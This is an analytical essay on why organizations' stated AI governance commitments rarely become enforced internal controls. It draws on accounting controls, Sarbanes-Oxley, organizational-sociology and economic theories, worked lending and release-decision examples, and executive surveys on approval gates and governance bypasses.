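# Why stated commitments to AI governance rarely become enforced internal controls

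## What makes a commitment an enforced control

AI governance, inside an organization, is the set of rules, roles and procedures by which its people decide which AI systems to build, buy and release, and on what conditions. The visible part is published statements such as principles, pledges and codes of conduct. The rest is the steps a project has to go through before anyone can use its product. A company can publish a promise about fairness or safety without giving anyone the job of checking it, and outsiders have no easy way to find out. Accountants, lawyers and sociologists were asking how often real checks back other kinds of corporate promise, and what distinguishes the organizations where they do, long before the question came up for AI.

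### Promises, policies and controls

A stated commitment is a public or internal promise about how an organization will develop or use AI. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, notes that statements from different institutions and countries converge on fairness, safety, accountability, privacy and transparency. It treats these principles as precursors to policies. A policy specifies who in the organization must do what, and when. Organizational sociologists use the term "decoupling" for cases where daily practice doesn't follow the written principle or policy.

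An internal control is a procedure that prevents or detects departures from an organization's rules and leaves a record. The idea comes from accounting, where the standard definition is that of COSO, a joint initiative of five private-sector organizations that publishes frameworks on control and fraud. COSO defines internal control as a process, carried out by a board, managers and other staff, "designed to provide reasonable assurance" that an organization meets its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. A written policy alone is not a control, because people have to carry the process out. CIO Wiki's *COSO Internal Control Integrated Framework* lists the usual reasons the assurance is not absolute: people misjudge and make mistakes, two employees can collude, and managers can override the system.

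Preventive controls act before an unwanted event, like a payment system that releases no money without two signatures. Detective controls find the event afterwards, like a monthly comparison of the company's books with its bank statements. COSO places detection after the initial processing but before the process has reached its final objective, while the problem can still be corrected. McGill University's *Internal Controls* lists authorizations, approvals, reconciliations and performance reviews among the activities that can do either job.

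Many of the promises organizations make about AI concern what they will do before release, and these can be enforced only if something can block the release. An approval gate is a preventive control that stops a project from going ahead until a named person or body has approved it based on specified evidence. An override is a decision to go ahead against the gate's result or without going through the gate.

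### Five tests of a binding gate

A review step with the word "approval" in its name may or may not stop anything. It binds if it passes five tests:

1. Trigger: project staff cannot define away the event that sends their work to the gate.
2. Evidence: a written standard, older than the results, fixes what the project has to show.
3. Decider: the person who approves does not answer to the project's owner.
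4. Default: the answer is "no" until approval arrives.
5. Record: every override leaves an entry with a name, a date and a reason.

Triggers tend to fail when their definitions leave room for interpretation. If a gate covers "new models", a team with a deadline can describe its work as an update to an old one. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind them. The exclusion is sensible, but it gives a hurried team a reason to call its tool simple. A trigger is harder to avoid when it is an event that software can detect, such as a change to the file that scores applicants, and when someone outside the project keeps a full inventory of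 what is in use.

The standard of evidence has to be set before anyone sees the result, because people who have seen it and want the launch will find reasons why it is good enough.

The regulators' standard for the decider is "effective challenge," which means critical analysis by experts with competence, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get things changed. The Federal Reserve and its partners add that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review, not on how the bank organizes its risk function. That is fair as a point about analysis, since an independent reviewer who does not understand the model will catch little. But organization matters for a gate, because a reviewer whose promotion depends on the head of the product can do excellent analysis and then sign off anyway.

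The default determines what happens when nobody makes a decision. If a project may proceed unless reviewers object within ten days, it can go ahead because the reviewers were too busy to look at it. The bank guidance generally calls for validation before a model is first used, but it allows an exception for urgent business needs. In that case, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limits, tell the people concerned, and restrict or closely monitor the model's use. The validation requirement can still be binding with such an exception, as long as someone other than the project's owner decides what counts as urgent.

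Overrides are sometimes right. A lender that discovers a fault in its live model, for example, may have to replace it with an untested one the same afternoon. Overrides are recorded so that somebody else can see how often they happen. If nine releases in ten go through by exception, exceptions have become the normal route to release, but without a log an outsider could not tell the gate from one that every project passes.

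A gate can pass all five tests and still do no good if its threshold is based on the wrong measure. Researchers call it means-ends decoupling when people follow a policy without achieving its purpose. Gates also take staff time and money, so a looser check may be better for a low-risk tool.

### One promise, from website to gate

An imaginary lender promises to "test credit models for bias". At first the promise is a sentence on its website. Later the lender blocks any credit model from use until it has been tested.

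| Test | Sentence on the website | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff decide what counts as a credit model and when a test is due | Any change to the software that approves or prices loans |
| Evidence | No definition of bias, so any test with any result will do | Each group's approval rate is at least 80% of the highest group's, on a sample and by a method that the lender fixed in advance |
| Decider | Nobody in particular | The head of model risk, who reports to the chief risk officer and has no sales target |
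| Default | A model goes live when the product team is ready | The deployment system blocks any model without an approval number |
| Record | None | Only the chief executive can override, in writing and for 30 days; the log goes to the board's audit committee every quarter |

Suppose the product team brings a new student-loan model to the gate. On the test sample, the model would approve 620 of 1,000 White applicants (62%) and 450 of 1,000 Black applicants (45%). The ratio of those rates is about 0.73, which is below 0.80, so the head of model risk refuses to let it launch. The team removes one input, the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, and retrains. The second model approves 600 and 500, a ratio of 0.83, and passes. With only the website sentence in place, the lender could have run the same test, launched the first model despite the 0.73, and truthfully told its customers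 that it tests its credit models for bias.

The 80% figure follows a rule of thumb from US employment law, and another lender might defend a different one. It is harder to decide how much accuracy the lender should give up if the second model predicts defaults slightly worse than the first. Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored fair lending testing at the lending company Upstart, reported that after extended discussions and analyses the parties still could not agree on how to judge whether a less discriminatory model performs comparably to the existing one. A lender that doesn't settle this in advance will have to argue about it at the gate, under pressure to meet a launch date.

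Federal rules now give less help with such questions. An April 2026 rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removes the "effects test" from its equal-credit regulation as of July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, whatever the lender intended. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig write in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau. For now, a bias threshold depends more on the lender's own policy and on state law.

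Earnest Operations, a student loan company that uses algorithmic models to decide on applications and prices, allegedly had written rules that it did not follow. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office reported a settlement with the company in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations. According to the settlement document, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive a certification that each new underwriting criterion complied with fair lending policy, but the officer never received one. Another written policy allowed only a senior credit officer or a credit committee to make exceptions to the models' recommendations. The office alleged that underwriters overrode the models on approvals and prices at their own discretion until 2018 and had no practice for recording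 it. On this account, Earnest's policies specified when a review was required, but nothing stopped decisions from going ahead without one or ensured that they were recorded.

The settlement requires Earnest to set up an oversight team under a responsible chair, inventory its underwriting models at least once a year, and test them annually for fair lending. Earnest must also run further tests after "trigger events", which may include an update, a new model or a credible complaint from an employee. It must document its algorithmic underwriting decisions and keep the records for four years. These terms make the company's testing far easier to inspect. But they don't set a passing standard or require Earnest to keep a model out of use until it passes, so Earnest still decides which test results stop a launch, as long as it obeys the law.

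### Who checks the gate

Large organizations often divide this work according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. In *The Three Lines Model*, people in first-line roles, such as the lender's credit team, deliver the product and own its risks. People in second-line roles, such as the head of model risk, provide expertise on risk, monitor it and challenge how it is managed. The third line is internal audit, an in-house function that tests whether controls work and reports to management and the board.

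The approver in the second line is still part of management. The IIA describes specialists who set limits and make risk decisions as directly involved in operations. The lender's chief executive can therefore overrule a refusal by the head of model risk, which is why the log matters. Internal audit is outside that chain of command. Its independence depends on accountability to the board, free access to people and data, and freedom from interference in its work.

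Internal auditors should not approve models themselves, because they would then have to audit their own approvals. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, auditors likewise judge whether model risk practices are rigorous and effective and leave validation to others. At the lender, an auditor would compare the list of every model that went live during the year with the approval log and look for models missing from the log.

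The auditor needs to report its findings to people who do not work for the chief executive. In a listed company, this is the audit committee, the board committee that oversees financial reporting and the auditors.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, gave audit committees strong powers after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 bars stock exchanges from listing a company whose audit committee does not meet the law's requirements. Every member must be an independent director, which rules out taking consulting fees from the company or being affiliated with it or its subsidiaries. The committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor and resolves disagreements between the auditor and management. It can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense, and it must give employees a confidential, anonymous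 way to raise concerns about accounting.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must confirm that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that they are responsible for internal controls and have evaluated them within the previous 90 days. They must also tell the auditors and the audit committee about any material weakness (a flaw serious enough that a major misstatement might go unnoticed) and any fraud, however small, by people with a significant role in the controls.

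Section 404 also requires management to report every year on whether the controls over financial reporting are effective, and the outside auditor to attest to that assessment. Congress has since exempted smaller companies and "emerging growth companies", a category for newer entrants to the stock market, from the auditor's attestation. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed keeping the attestation only for companies whose publicly traded shares have been worth at least $2 billion for two years running, according to the law firm Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The law professor Georgiev (2026), who opposes the proposal in its current form, calculates that about 81% of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis would then not need the attestation.

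Section 406 nearly meets the record test because it requires a listed company to promptly disclose any waiver of its ethics code for senior financial officers.

### How far the accounting comparison holds

Financial reporting is a useful comparison because it poses the same problem in a form that researchers can measure. A company assures outsiders that its accounts are true, the outsiders cannot check, and the people who keep the books may gain from flattering figures. Sarbanes-Oxley turned that general assurance into dated statements by named people. Thousands of companies made this change over the same few years, so researchers can compare companies with one another and the years before with the years after. The end of each quarter triggers the requirement, and a company cannot avoid that trigger by redefining it.

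The comparison with financial auditing is weakest on evidence. Accountants work to agreed standards, and the U.S. Congress let the SEC recognize a private body's accounting principles as "generally accepted" on condition that most of the body's trustees come from outside the audit firms and that it decides by majority vote. An auditor who refuses to sign can therefore point to a rule that the client did not write. The auditors are licensed accountants in firms that register with a federal oversight board, and the law bars them from selling bookkeeping or internal audit services to the companies they audit. The board also has a standard for audit firms' own quality controls. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the SEC gave this standard final approval in November 2026 and that it takes effect on December 15.

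AI safety has few agreed standards and few accredited auditors. Banking has come as close as any industry to a common method for checking models, but the guidance from the Federal Reserve and its partners excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is not enforceable either, since a bank that ignores it faces criticism only if it breaks the law or engages in unsafe practices. According to Smith and colleagues, foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which others build, are also too opaque for outsiders to audit. An organization that builds an AI gate therefore has to write much of the standard itself, and the people who want the release may well help decide what counts as passing.

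Sarbanes-Oxley also stops short of a gate in one respect, because section 404 requires managers to report a material weakness but lets the company keep operating while they repair it. Disclosure works reasonably well for accounts, because a company can restate last year's figures, but less well for AI, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Accounting is a better guide to how to assign decisions and keep records, which is much the same in AI, than to standards of evidence, which auditors inherited and AI developers are still writing.

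Evidence on AI commitments comes from surveys, public scorecards, interviews inside companies, and the release decisions of the developers that train the most capable models. Evidence from outside AI covers a longer period and comes from investigations into corporate scandals and from statistical and experimental studies of compliance programs, internal audit and boards.

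## Theories of why organizations promise more than they enforce

A company that publishes an AI policy without building the controls to enforce it may be deceiving its customers, but most scholars who study such gaps ask what a company gains from an unenforced policy and what it would lose by enforcing it. Sociologists and lawyers have mostly studied the gains, which are reputation and protection in court. Economists have paid more attention to what a company gives up by keeping a promise when the time comes.

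### Legitimacy and decoupling

The founding text of decoupling theory, Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), covers organizations in general, with schools and hospitals among its main examples. It separates an organization's daily work from its formal structure, which consists of departments and positions and the goals and policies that link them on paper. Earlier theorists assumed that organizations adopt formal structures because these coordinate work well, but field researchers kept finding broken rules and decisions that nobody carried out. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt structures the surrounding society already regards as proper, because customers, investors, courts and officials then accept the organizations as legitimate. Legitimacy brings money and makes survival more likely, whether or not the structure improves the work.

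They call such structures "myths" because people assume they are useful without checking, though the assumption may be true. A company needs No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement", they write, because without them it risks a negligence claim or the closure of its building. Economic analyses can reassure investors although nobody reads or believes them, and if the plan fails, managers can point to the analyses to show that they were prudent. A responsible AI policy may likewise reassure investors and help managers show that they were prudent.

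A general rule often fits a particular job badly, and following it costs money. An organization could refuse the rule, but it would lose support. It could admit that the policy does not suit its work, but that would discredit the policy. It could promise reform, but that would imply that its present arrangements are no good. Decoupling avoids these problems by keeping the policy while letting the work follow practical needs. Managers delegate to professionals without close supervision, state goals vaguely, and count activity instead of results (in the article's example, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them). They also avoid inspection, since it would produce a public record of the gap between policy and practice. If this is right, a decoupled organization has good reason not to keep a log of overrides.

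Organizations can promise more than they enforce without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan describe the resulting confidence as "in no way fraudulent", because employees assume that their colleagues act in good faith and informal cooperation keeps the work going. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012), which drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations, found that some managers deliberately decoupled policy from practice where outsiders knew too little to catch them. Others drifted into it because their stakeholders wanted incompatible things and the managers could not agree on a response. Inspection would help against deliberate decoupling, but it would do little for a company that has never decided what its promise means.

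The theory predicts less decoupling where customers can easily judge an organization's output, because the organization then has to keep its structure in line with its work. Buyers and governments can inspect a car and condemn it, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. An AI company's customers can tell within a day whether a model writes good code, but not whether the company tested it for bias or postponed a launch when a test went badly. We should therefore expect the company to control a model's performance tightly and enforce its promises about the model loosely.

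The 1977 article argues for its theory with illustrations and proposes studies that could test it. It reports no results, so it is not evidence of how common the gap is. Researchers have since applied the idea to AI ethics teams, for example in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024).

### Policies that people follow to no effect

Pressure for transparency has made it riskier for organizations to ignore their own policies, so more of them may now follow policies that fail to serve their purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means-ends decoupling. They argue that it has become more common and does more harm than the gap between policy and practice, which researchers have concentrated on.

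The imaginary lender's bias gate shows how this can happen. The second student-loan model passed because its approval rates were close enough, but the gate doesn't check loan prices. If the model charges approved Black applicants two percentage points more interest than White applicants with the same credit history, the lender is treating people unequally even though all its staff have followed the policy.

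Bromley and Powell expect organizations with means-ends decoupling to grow more complicated internally, reform themselves perpetually, and divert resources from their core goals. Staff who cannot tell whether a procedure works tend to add another one. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) summarize the conditions that favor this decoupling: outcomes are hard to measure, people inside the organization champion an outside cause, and outside demands come from a fragmented environment. They consider AI ethics a good candidate for it.

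Stricter rules may not solve this problem. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) examines voluntary sustainability standards, which govern work whose causes and effects are hard to trace. Uniform rules and strong incentives make companies more likely to comply but less able to adapt when the rules miss their goal. An AI gate involves the same trade-off. A threshold that nobody can alter stops a team from loosening it to meet a deadline, but it also preserves any mistakes in its design. The lender could manage this by letting someone without a sales target revise the threshold on fixed dates, and never while a model is waiting for approval.

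### Vague law and symbolic structures

Courts can punish a company for breaking a promise that the law has turned into a duty, but the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in a 1992 article that law can also widen the gap between what organizations promise and what they enforce. Her example was the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *Organizations and Law*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's notes on her work, explains that the Act banned discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to interpret it and measure their own compliance. They responded with visible signs of good faith, such as equal opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules, which Edelman calls symbolic structures. Some of these structures changed how managers hired and promoted people, but employers could also create them without changing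 those decisions.

Edelman's later book *Working Law* (2016) explains how these structures came to influence courts. Lawyers and personnel specialists tell companies what the vague law requires, companies copy one another's answers, and managers come to treat legal complaints as ordinary personnel problems. Eventually judges accept the common structures as evidence that the employer treated people fairly. Edelman calls this the endogeneity of law, meaning that the organizations a law regulates end up supplying much of its content.

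Harassment cases illustrate the last step. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defense against some claims over harassment by supervisors, provided that the employer took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, notes that the Court never said a policy alone would be enough, but that some lower courts have treated it as enough. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled for an employer that had a policy, a two-hour training session, and a complaint procedure that the employee had not used. In another case, an employee had complained informally to three managers, but the court held that the company did not know about the harassment because the employee had not used the channels named in its policy. These cases show that courts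 can defer to paper structures, but they are too few to establish how often this happens.

In *Do policymakers mean what they say?*, Ramoglou, Ranadeva and Soobaroyen (2024) question decoupling theorists' usual assumption that lawmakers want the results they ask for. If legislators mainly want voters to see them act, a company satisfies them by producing a policy document, and officials have little reason to check whether the company follows it.

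### Cosmetic compliance

Krawiec, a law professor, puts more weight on calculation by companies. US law reduces or removes a company's liability if the company can show that it had an "effective" compliance program. The usual signs of such a program are a written code, training, audits, a hotline and a senior person in charge. Any company can copy these signs, and a court that examines them after an offense can hardly tell whether the program ever worked. A firm that profits from misconduct can therefore set up a program that only looks effective, keep the profits, and pay less if it is caught.

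Under the 1991 federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, a judge sets a base fine and multiplies it by a factor between 0.05 and 4, depending on how culpable the organization was. An effective compliance program can cut the fine by up to 60%. Courts granted this reduction to only two organizations between 1994 and 2001, but environmental and health officials also came to offer lower penalties to companies with such programs.

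A company might have two reasons to prefer a compliance program that does not work. Misconduct may be profitable for the company because penalties are low or detection is unlikely, or it may be profitable only for the managers, who collect the bonuses while shareholders bear most of the losses. Krawiec does not think most managers are like this, and she points out that honest ones have to buy the same expensive structures to avoid harsh treatment when something goes wrong. Her explanation for the system's survival resembles Edelman's. Any law leaves gaps, and companies and the professionals who sell compliance have the most at stake in filling them.

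### Measured and unmeasured work

A company can sincerely want both fast releases and careful checks and still get only the releases. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why in a 1991 article on employees with more than one task. In a simple version of their model, an engineer divides her effort between shipping features, *s*, and checking them for harm, *c*. Her employer can count features but cannot observe how carefully she checks. It pays her a fixed salary plus a bonus *b* for each unit of shipping, so her pay is

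salary + *b* × *s*.

How tired she gets depends only on her total effort, *s* + *c*. An extra hour of shipping earns her *b*, while an extra hour of checking is equally tiring and earns nothing. If the bonus is above zero, she does best to put all her effort into shipping. If it is zero, neither task pays more, so she may as well divide her time as her employer asks, up to the amount of work she is willing to do for her salary.

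Suppose an employer wants an engineer to spend 30 hours a week shipping and 10 checking, and introduces a bonus of $50 per hour of shipping. The engineer now gives up $500 a week in bonuses by doing the checks. If the checks matter enough, the employer does better with a flat salary, even though it can measure shipping perfectly.

The result is less extreme in practice, because many engineers care about safety and would give up some money for it. But an engineer who would give up $50 an hour to do the checks properly may not give up $500. Employers can also separate the jobs, so that one person ships and another checks without a bonus for shipping, which is why the imaginary lender's head of model risk has no sales target. They can't do this at the top, where a single chief executive has to weigh revenue against safety and is usually paid in part for revenue.

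### The promise when the bill arrives

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when it is made but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who made the idea famous in 1977, used the example of a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain. The government can say it won't build flood defenses there, but once people have built houses, it will want to protect them. People who foresee this will build.

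An AI developer's pledge can fail in the same way. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that fails its safety test. Customers believe the promise, which adds $15 million in sales per model. Then a model fails. Delaying it for repairs would cost the company $30 million. Releasing it carries a 2% chance of an accident that would cost the company $500 million and outsiders $3 billion.

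- Delay costs the company $30 million.
- Release costs the company 2% of $500 million, or $10 million on average.
- Release costs outsiders 2% of $3 billion, or $60 million on average.

The company releases because doing so saves it $20 million. Counting everyone's losses, the expected cost of release is $70 million, and the company should have waited. The $15 million in goodwill does not affect the choice, because the company has already earned it.

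The company would be better off if it could bind itself to its pledge. If one model in five fails the test, keeping the pledge costs an extra $20 million for each failure, or an average of $4 million per model, well below the $15 million that a credible pledge brings in. But customers who work out the company's incentives will expect it to break its word and will pay nothing extra for the pledge.

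If the company must also pay a $100 million penalty when someone detects that it overrode the pledge, release costs it $10 million + *p* × $100 million, where *p* is the chance of detection. This exceeds the $30 million cost of delay only when *p* is above 20%. A $400 million penalty would deter release at any chance above 5%. At a 1% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion, which is why an unrecorded override is so hard to deter. Losing future goodwill can also act as a penalty, since $15 million a year for seven years is roughly $100 million, but customers can withdraw their goodwill only if they find out about the override.

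According to Krawiec, the US Sentencing Commission once considered basing corporate fines on the harm to society and the probability of detection. It rejected the proposal as unworkable, partly because it had no reliable data on detection rates for each offense.

Lawmakers could instead make the company pay for all the harm after an accident. Its expected loss from release would then be $70 million, and it would wait. This works only if the company can pay. A company worth $1 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss would be at most $20 million and it would still release.

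All these figures also depend on the 2% accident estimate. If the people who want the launch estimate the chance at 0.5% instead, the expected loss to everyone falls to $17.5 million and release looks right for society too. A company can break its pledge this way without anyone considering it a breach.

### Competition raises the price of waiting

The $30 million cost of delay holds only if customers wait. If a rival is about to launch a similar model, some will leave, and each one who leaves adds to that cost. The chance of an accident and the $100 million penalty stay the same in this table.

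| Cost of delay to the company | Chance of detection at which it waits |
|---|---|
| $30 million | Above 20% |
| $60 million | Above 50% |
| $90 million | Above 80% |
| $120 million | None: even certain detection is too weak |

Most of the extra cost is a transfer to the rival, which gains the customers the company loses, so it is not a loss to society. The social case for waiting therefore remains about as strong as before, but the company has less and less reason to act on it. A rule that binds both companies would bring the cost of delay back toward $30 million and the threshold back toward 20%, which a pledge by one company cannot do. If the rival releases an equally risky model anyway, waiting also protects outsiders less, which gives the company an honest argument for going ahead.

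### When talk becomes practice

In a 2013 article on corporate social responsibility, the corporate communication scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defended promises that run ahead of practice, which they called "aspirational talk". They argued that talking is itself a kind of action. When managers announce an ideal in public, employees and critics can quote it back to them, and the company may gradually come to live up to it. If critics attack every gap between words and deeds, companies may learn to promise only what they already do. The argument is conceptual, and a company could use it to excuse any delay. It is more persuasive when the promise includes something critics can later check, such as a date or a test.

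Policies adopted only on paper can later become real. A 2010 article by András Tilcsik describes a government agency in a post-communist country whose officials disliked a reform that outside pressure had forced on them. They adopted it on paper and went on working as before. To keep up the paperwork, they needed staff with the right training, and the new recruits believed in the reform. As the recruits gained influence, the agency started to do what its documents described.

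Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an urban elementary school where accountability rules had long left teachers free to run their classrooms, until administrators began to enforce them. According to Carrigan's summary in *Inhabited institutionalism* (2020), staff "recoupled" their daily work to the policy, and the supposedly rational rules came to mean "turmoil" to them. The earlier gap between policy and practice had prevented conflict, and closing it took someone with authority who was willing to face that conflict.

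Recoupling can also last only as long as the inspection. Duncan and Everitt (2022) found that school principals often let teachers put on a "dog and pony show" during formal evaluations, teaching lessons that matched district policy but differed from their usual ones. An AI team could do the same for an annual audit. Its deployment log is a better guide to its usual practice than a scheduled audit because the log covers the rest of the year.

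These school and agency studies show that a policy existing only on paper can later be enforced, but they explain particular cases, so we can't infer how often this happens. In each case, someone inside had a reason to take the policy literally and the power to act on it. Public statements may bring such people into an organization, as the agency's hiring did, but don't give them the power to block decisions.

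### What each theory predicts

These theories don't estimate how often stated commitments become enforced controls, so they cannot by themselves show that this is rare. They do predict which companies will enforce their controls.

| Explanation | Companies that enforce will be those where |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy (Meyer and Rowan) | customers or officials can inspect whether the company kept its promise, as well as how the product performs |
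| Means and ends (Bromley and Powell) | staff can measure the harm itself and change the test when it misses |
| Symbolic structures (Edelman) | the law defines the required result, and courts look past the existence of a policy |
| Cosmetic compliance (Krawiec) | penalties depend on proof that controls worked, and managers share the losses from misconduct |
| Multiple tasks (Holmström and Milgrom) | reviewers earn nothing from a launch, and bonuses for shipping are small |
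| Time inconsistency | someone outside the project is likely to detect an override, the penalty is large, and rivals face the same rule |
| Aspirational talk (Christensen and colleagues) | managers made specific public promises early, and employees or critics hold them to their words |
| Recoupling (Tilcsik, Hallett) | people who believe in the policy have gained the power to impose it |

The theories differ most clearly in their predictions about publicity. Under the legitimacy theory, public attention to AI risk should lead companies to add policies, committees and job titles, but change little about which models they hold back. Defenders of aspirational talk would expect the companies that made the boldest early promises to be blocking more launches a few years later. Counting published principles cannot show which theory is right, because both predict an increase.

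## What surveys and public scorecards measure

Surveys and public scorecards cover enough companies to suggest how often promises about AI come with real checks. Executives answer survey questions about their own organizations, while outsiders produce the scorecards by grading named companies, mostly on documents those companies publish.

### What executives report

For *The AI Governance Gap* (May 2026), the American Arbitration Association's research institute, the AAA-ICDR Institute, surveyed 500 general counsel, technology leaders and other senior executives at organizations with annual revenue of $100 million or more. In the survey, 87% said their organization had formal principles or policies for AI, but only 22% said these worked effectively in practice. Another 56% described good structures but inconsistent execution, and 20% saw a significant gap between policy and practice.

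The institute also asked at which stages organizations apply their governance procedures. Of those surveyed, 72% apply them during development and testing and 44% during monitoring after release, but only 37% apply them at deployment readiness, where an approval gate belongs. Based on these answers, a system can be carefully tested and still reach customers without anyone formally deciding that the results were good enough. For problems with a system's behavior after that, 33% have a clear escalation process and 42% handle them informally, case by case.

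*Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), from the accounting and consulting firm EY, reports a higher figure for the formal power to stop a project. A polling company questioned 500 US leaders, from directors to presidents, at technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Half said their AI governance or ethics leaders have full independent authority to halt a high-priority or revenue-generating project that fails safety and ethical guardrails. Another 42% said a halt must involve the board or the chief executive.

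The share of executives who said their governance leader can halt AI projects is the strongest survey evidence against the word "rarely", but other answers in the same EY poll weaken it. The executives reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives run without formal approval or oversight, and a governance leader can't halt a project that nobody submits. Asked about priorities, 85% said their company puts speed to market first and manages risks as the technology develops, while 15% said it prioritizes exhaustive vetting before launch. So at least 35% of respondents must work for a company that lets its governance leader halt projects but still prefers to launch early. This could happen if the guardrails are loose or the leader seldom uses the power. EY's release doesn't report how many projects were halted.

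In September 2026 EY (2026) published a smaller survey of 202 senior AI executives at US public companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. EY summarized the results by saying that processes and controls "are not keeping pace" with deployment. The adviser Neely (2026) reports in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* that 98% of respondents had a formal AI governance policy and 47% acknowledged bypassing governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026), an article in the trade publication Compliance Week, gives the same 47%.

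This is the closest any of the surveys comes to counting overrides, and it fits the time-inconsistency account of broken pledges. But a single bypass, ever, is enough for a company to count as a yes. If each company had made 30 deployments, a 2% chance of a bypass each time would leave about 45% of companies with at least one. With only three deployments each, the chance would have to be about 19% to give a similar result. The 47% is therefore compatible both with gates that are rarely bypassed and with gates that are bypassed about one time in five. With 202 respondents, the margin of error is also about seven points either way, and executives can report only the bypasses they know about.

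Neely adds that formal assurance reviews found problems in 92% of cases and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. This suggests that a proper review has consequences. The finding is weaker evidence about the average system, because companies probably send their riskiest systems for formal review, and "problems" may include small ones.

Boards could provide pressure that managers do not. The *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), from the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton, surveyed 950 senior leaders in ten industries. About three in four said their board had approved major AI investments, but 48% of boards had set no expectations for AI governance, and 46% had not made AI risk part of their continuing oversight. Grant Thornton's *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits* rated a board's oversight as strong if its members had attended AI briefings, set expectations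 for AI policy or governance, and integrated AI risk into their oversight. Only 11% of boards met this standard, and a board could meet it without ever seeing a list of overrides.

The gap between plans and execution predates the current wave of AI agents, software that carries out tasks with little supervision. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture published a survey of 1,000 organizations in 20 industries and 19 regions. They distinguished organizational measures, such as policies and roles, from operational measures that reduce the risk of a particular system. The researchers found considerable progress, but also gaps in putting plans into effect.

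More recent surveys cover AI agents specifically. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a poll of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and the research firm Oxford Economics. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* describes a survey of 3,235 leaders in 24 countries. The table compares some of their answers with those from the other surveys.

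| What respondents reported | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A formal AI governance policy | 98% | EY, September 2026, according to Neely |
| Formal principles or policies | 87% | AAA-ICDR Institute |
| Ability to halt an agent or revoke its access at once | 65% | EY and Oxford Economics, according to EconoTimes |
| A governance leader who can halt a major project alone | 50% | EY, February 2026 |
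| Governance procedures at deployment readiness | 37% | AAA-ICDR Institute |
| Policies that work effectively in practice | 22% | AAA-ICDR Institute |
| Strong confidence of passing an AI governance audit within 90 days | 22% | Grant Thornton |
| A mature governance model for agents | 21% | Deloitte, according to GRC Report |
| A tested response plan for AI failures | 20% | Grant Thornton |
| Monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all agents | 6% | EY and Oxford Economics, according to EconoTimes |

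The samples differ, so gaps of a few points aren't meaningful, but the share of organizations making a claim tends to fall as the claim becomes more demanding. A legal department can write a policy in a few weeks, while testing a response plan requires several teams to stop work and rehearse.

Some figures suggest that governance does get in the way of projects. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) cites a survey by OneTrust, a company that sells privacy and governance software, in which 96% of respondents said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative. But these delays don't show that reviews ever stop a project, since a form that takes a week to fill in slows one even if nobody ever refuses approval.

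### Who answers and who asks

All these percentages depend on executives' ability to judge their own companies. In EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025), only a third of companies had responsible controls for their current AI models. The next survey in the series, later that year, found that organizations had implemented an average of seven out of nine responsible AI measures (EY, 2025). Both figures can be true, though each alone gives a very different impression. If a third of companies have all nine measures and the rest have six, the average is seven.

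In the later survey, EY also asked the executives to pick suitable controls for a set of AI risks, and only 12% answered correctly. So many respondents who ticked most of the nine measures could not have judged whether those measures suited the risks.

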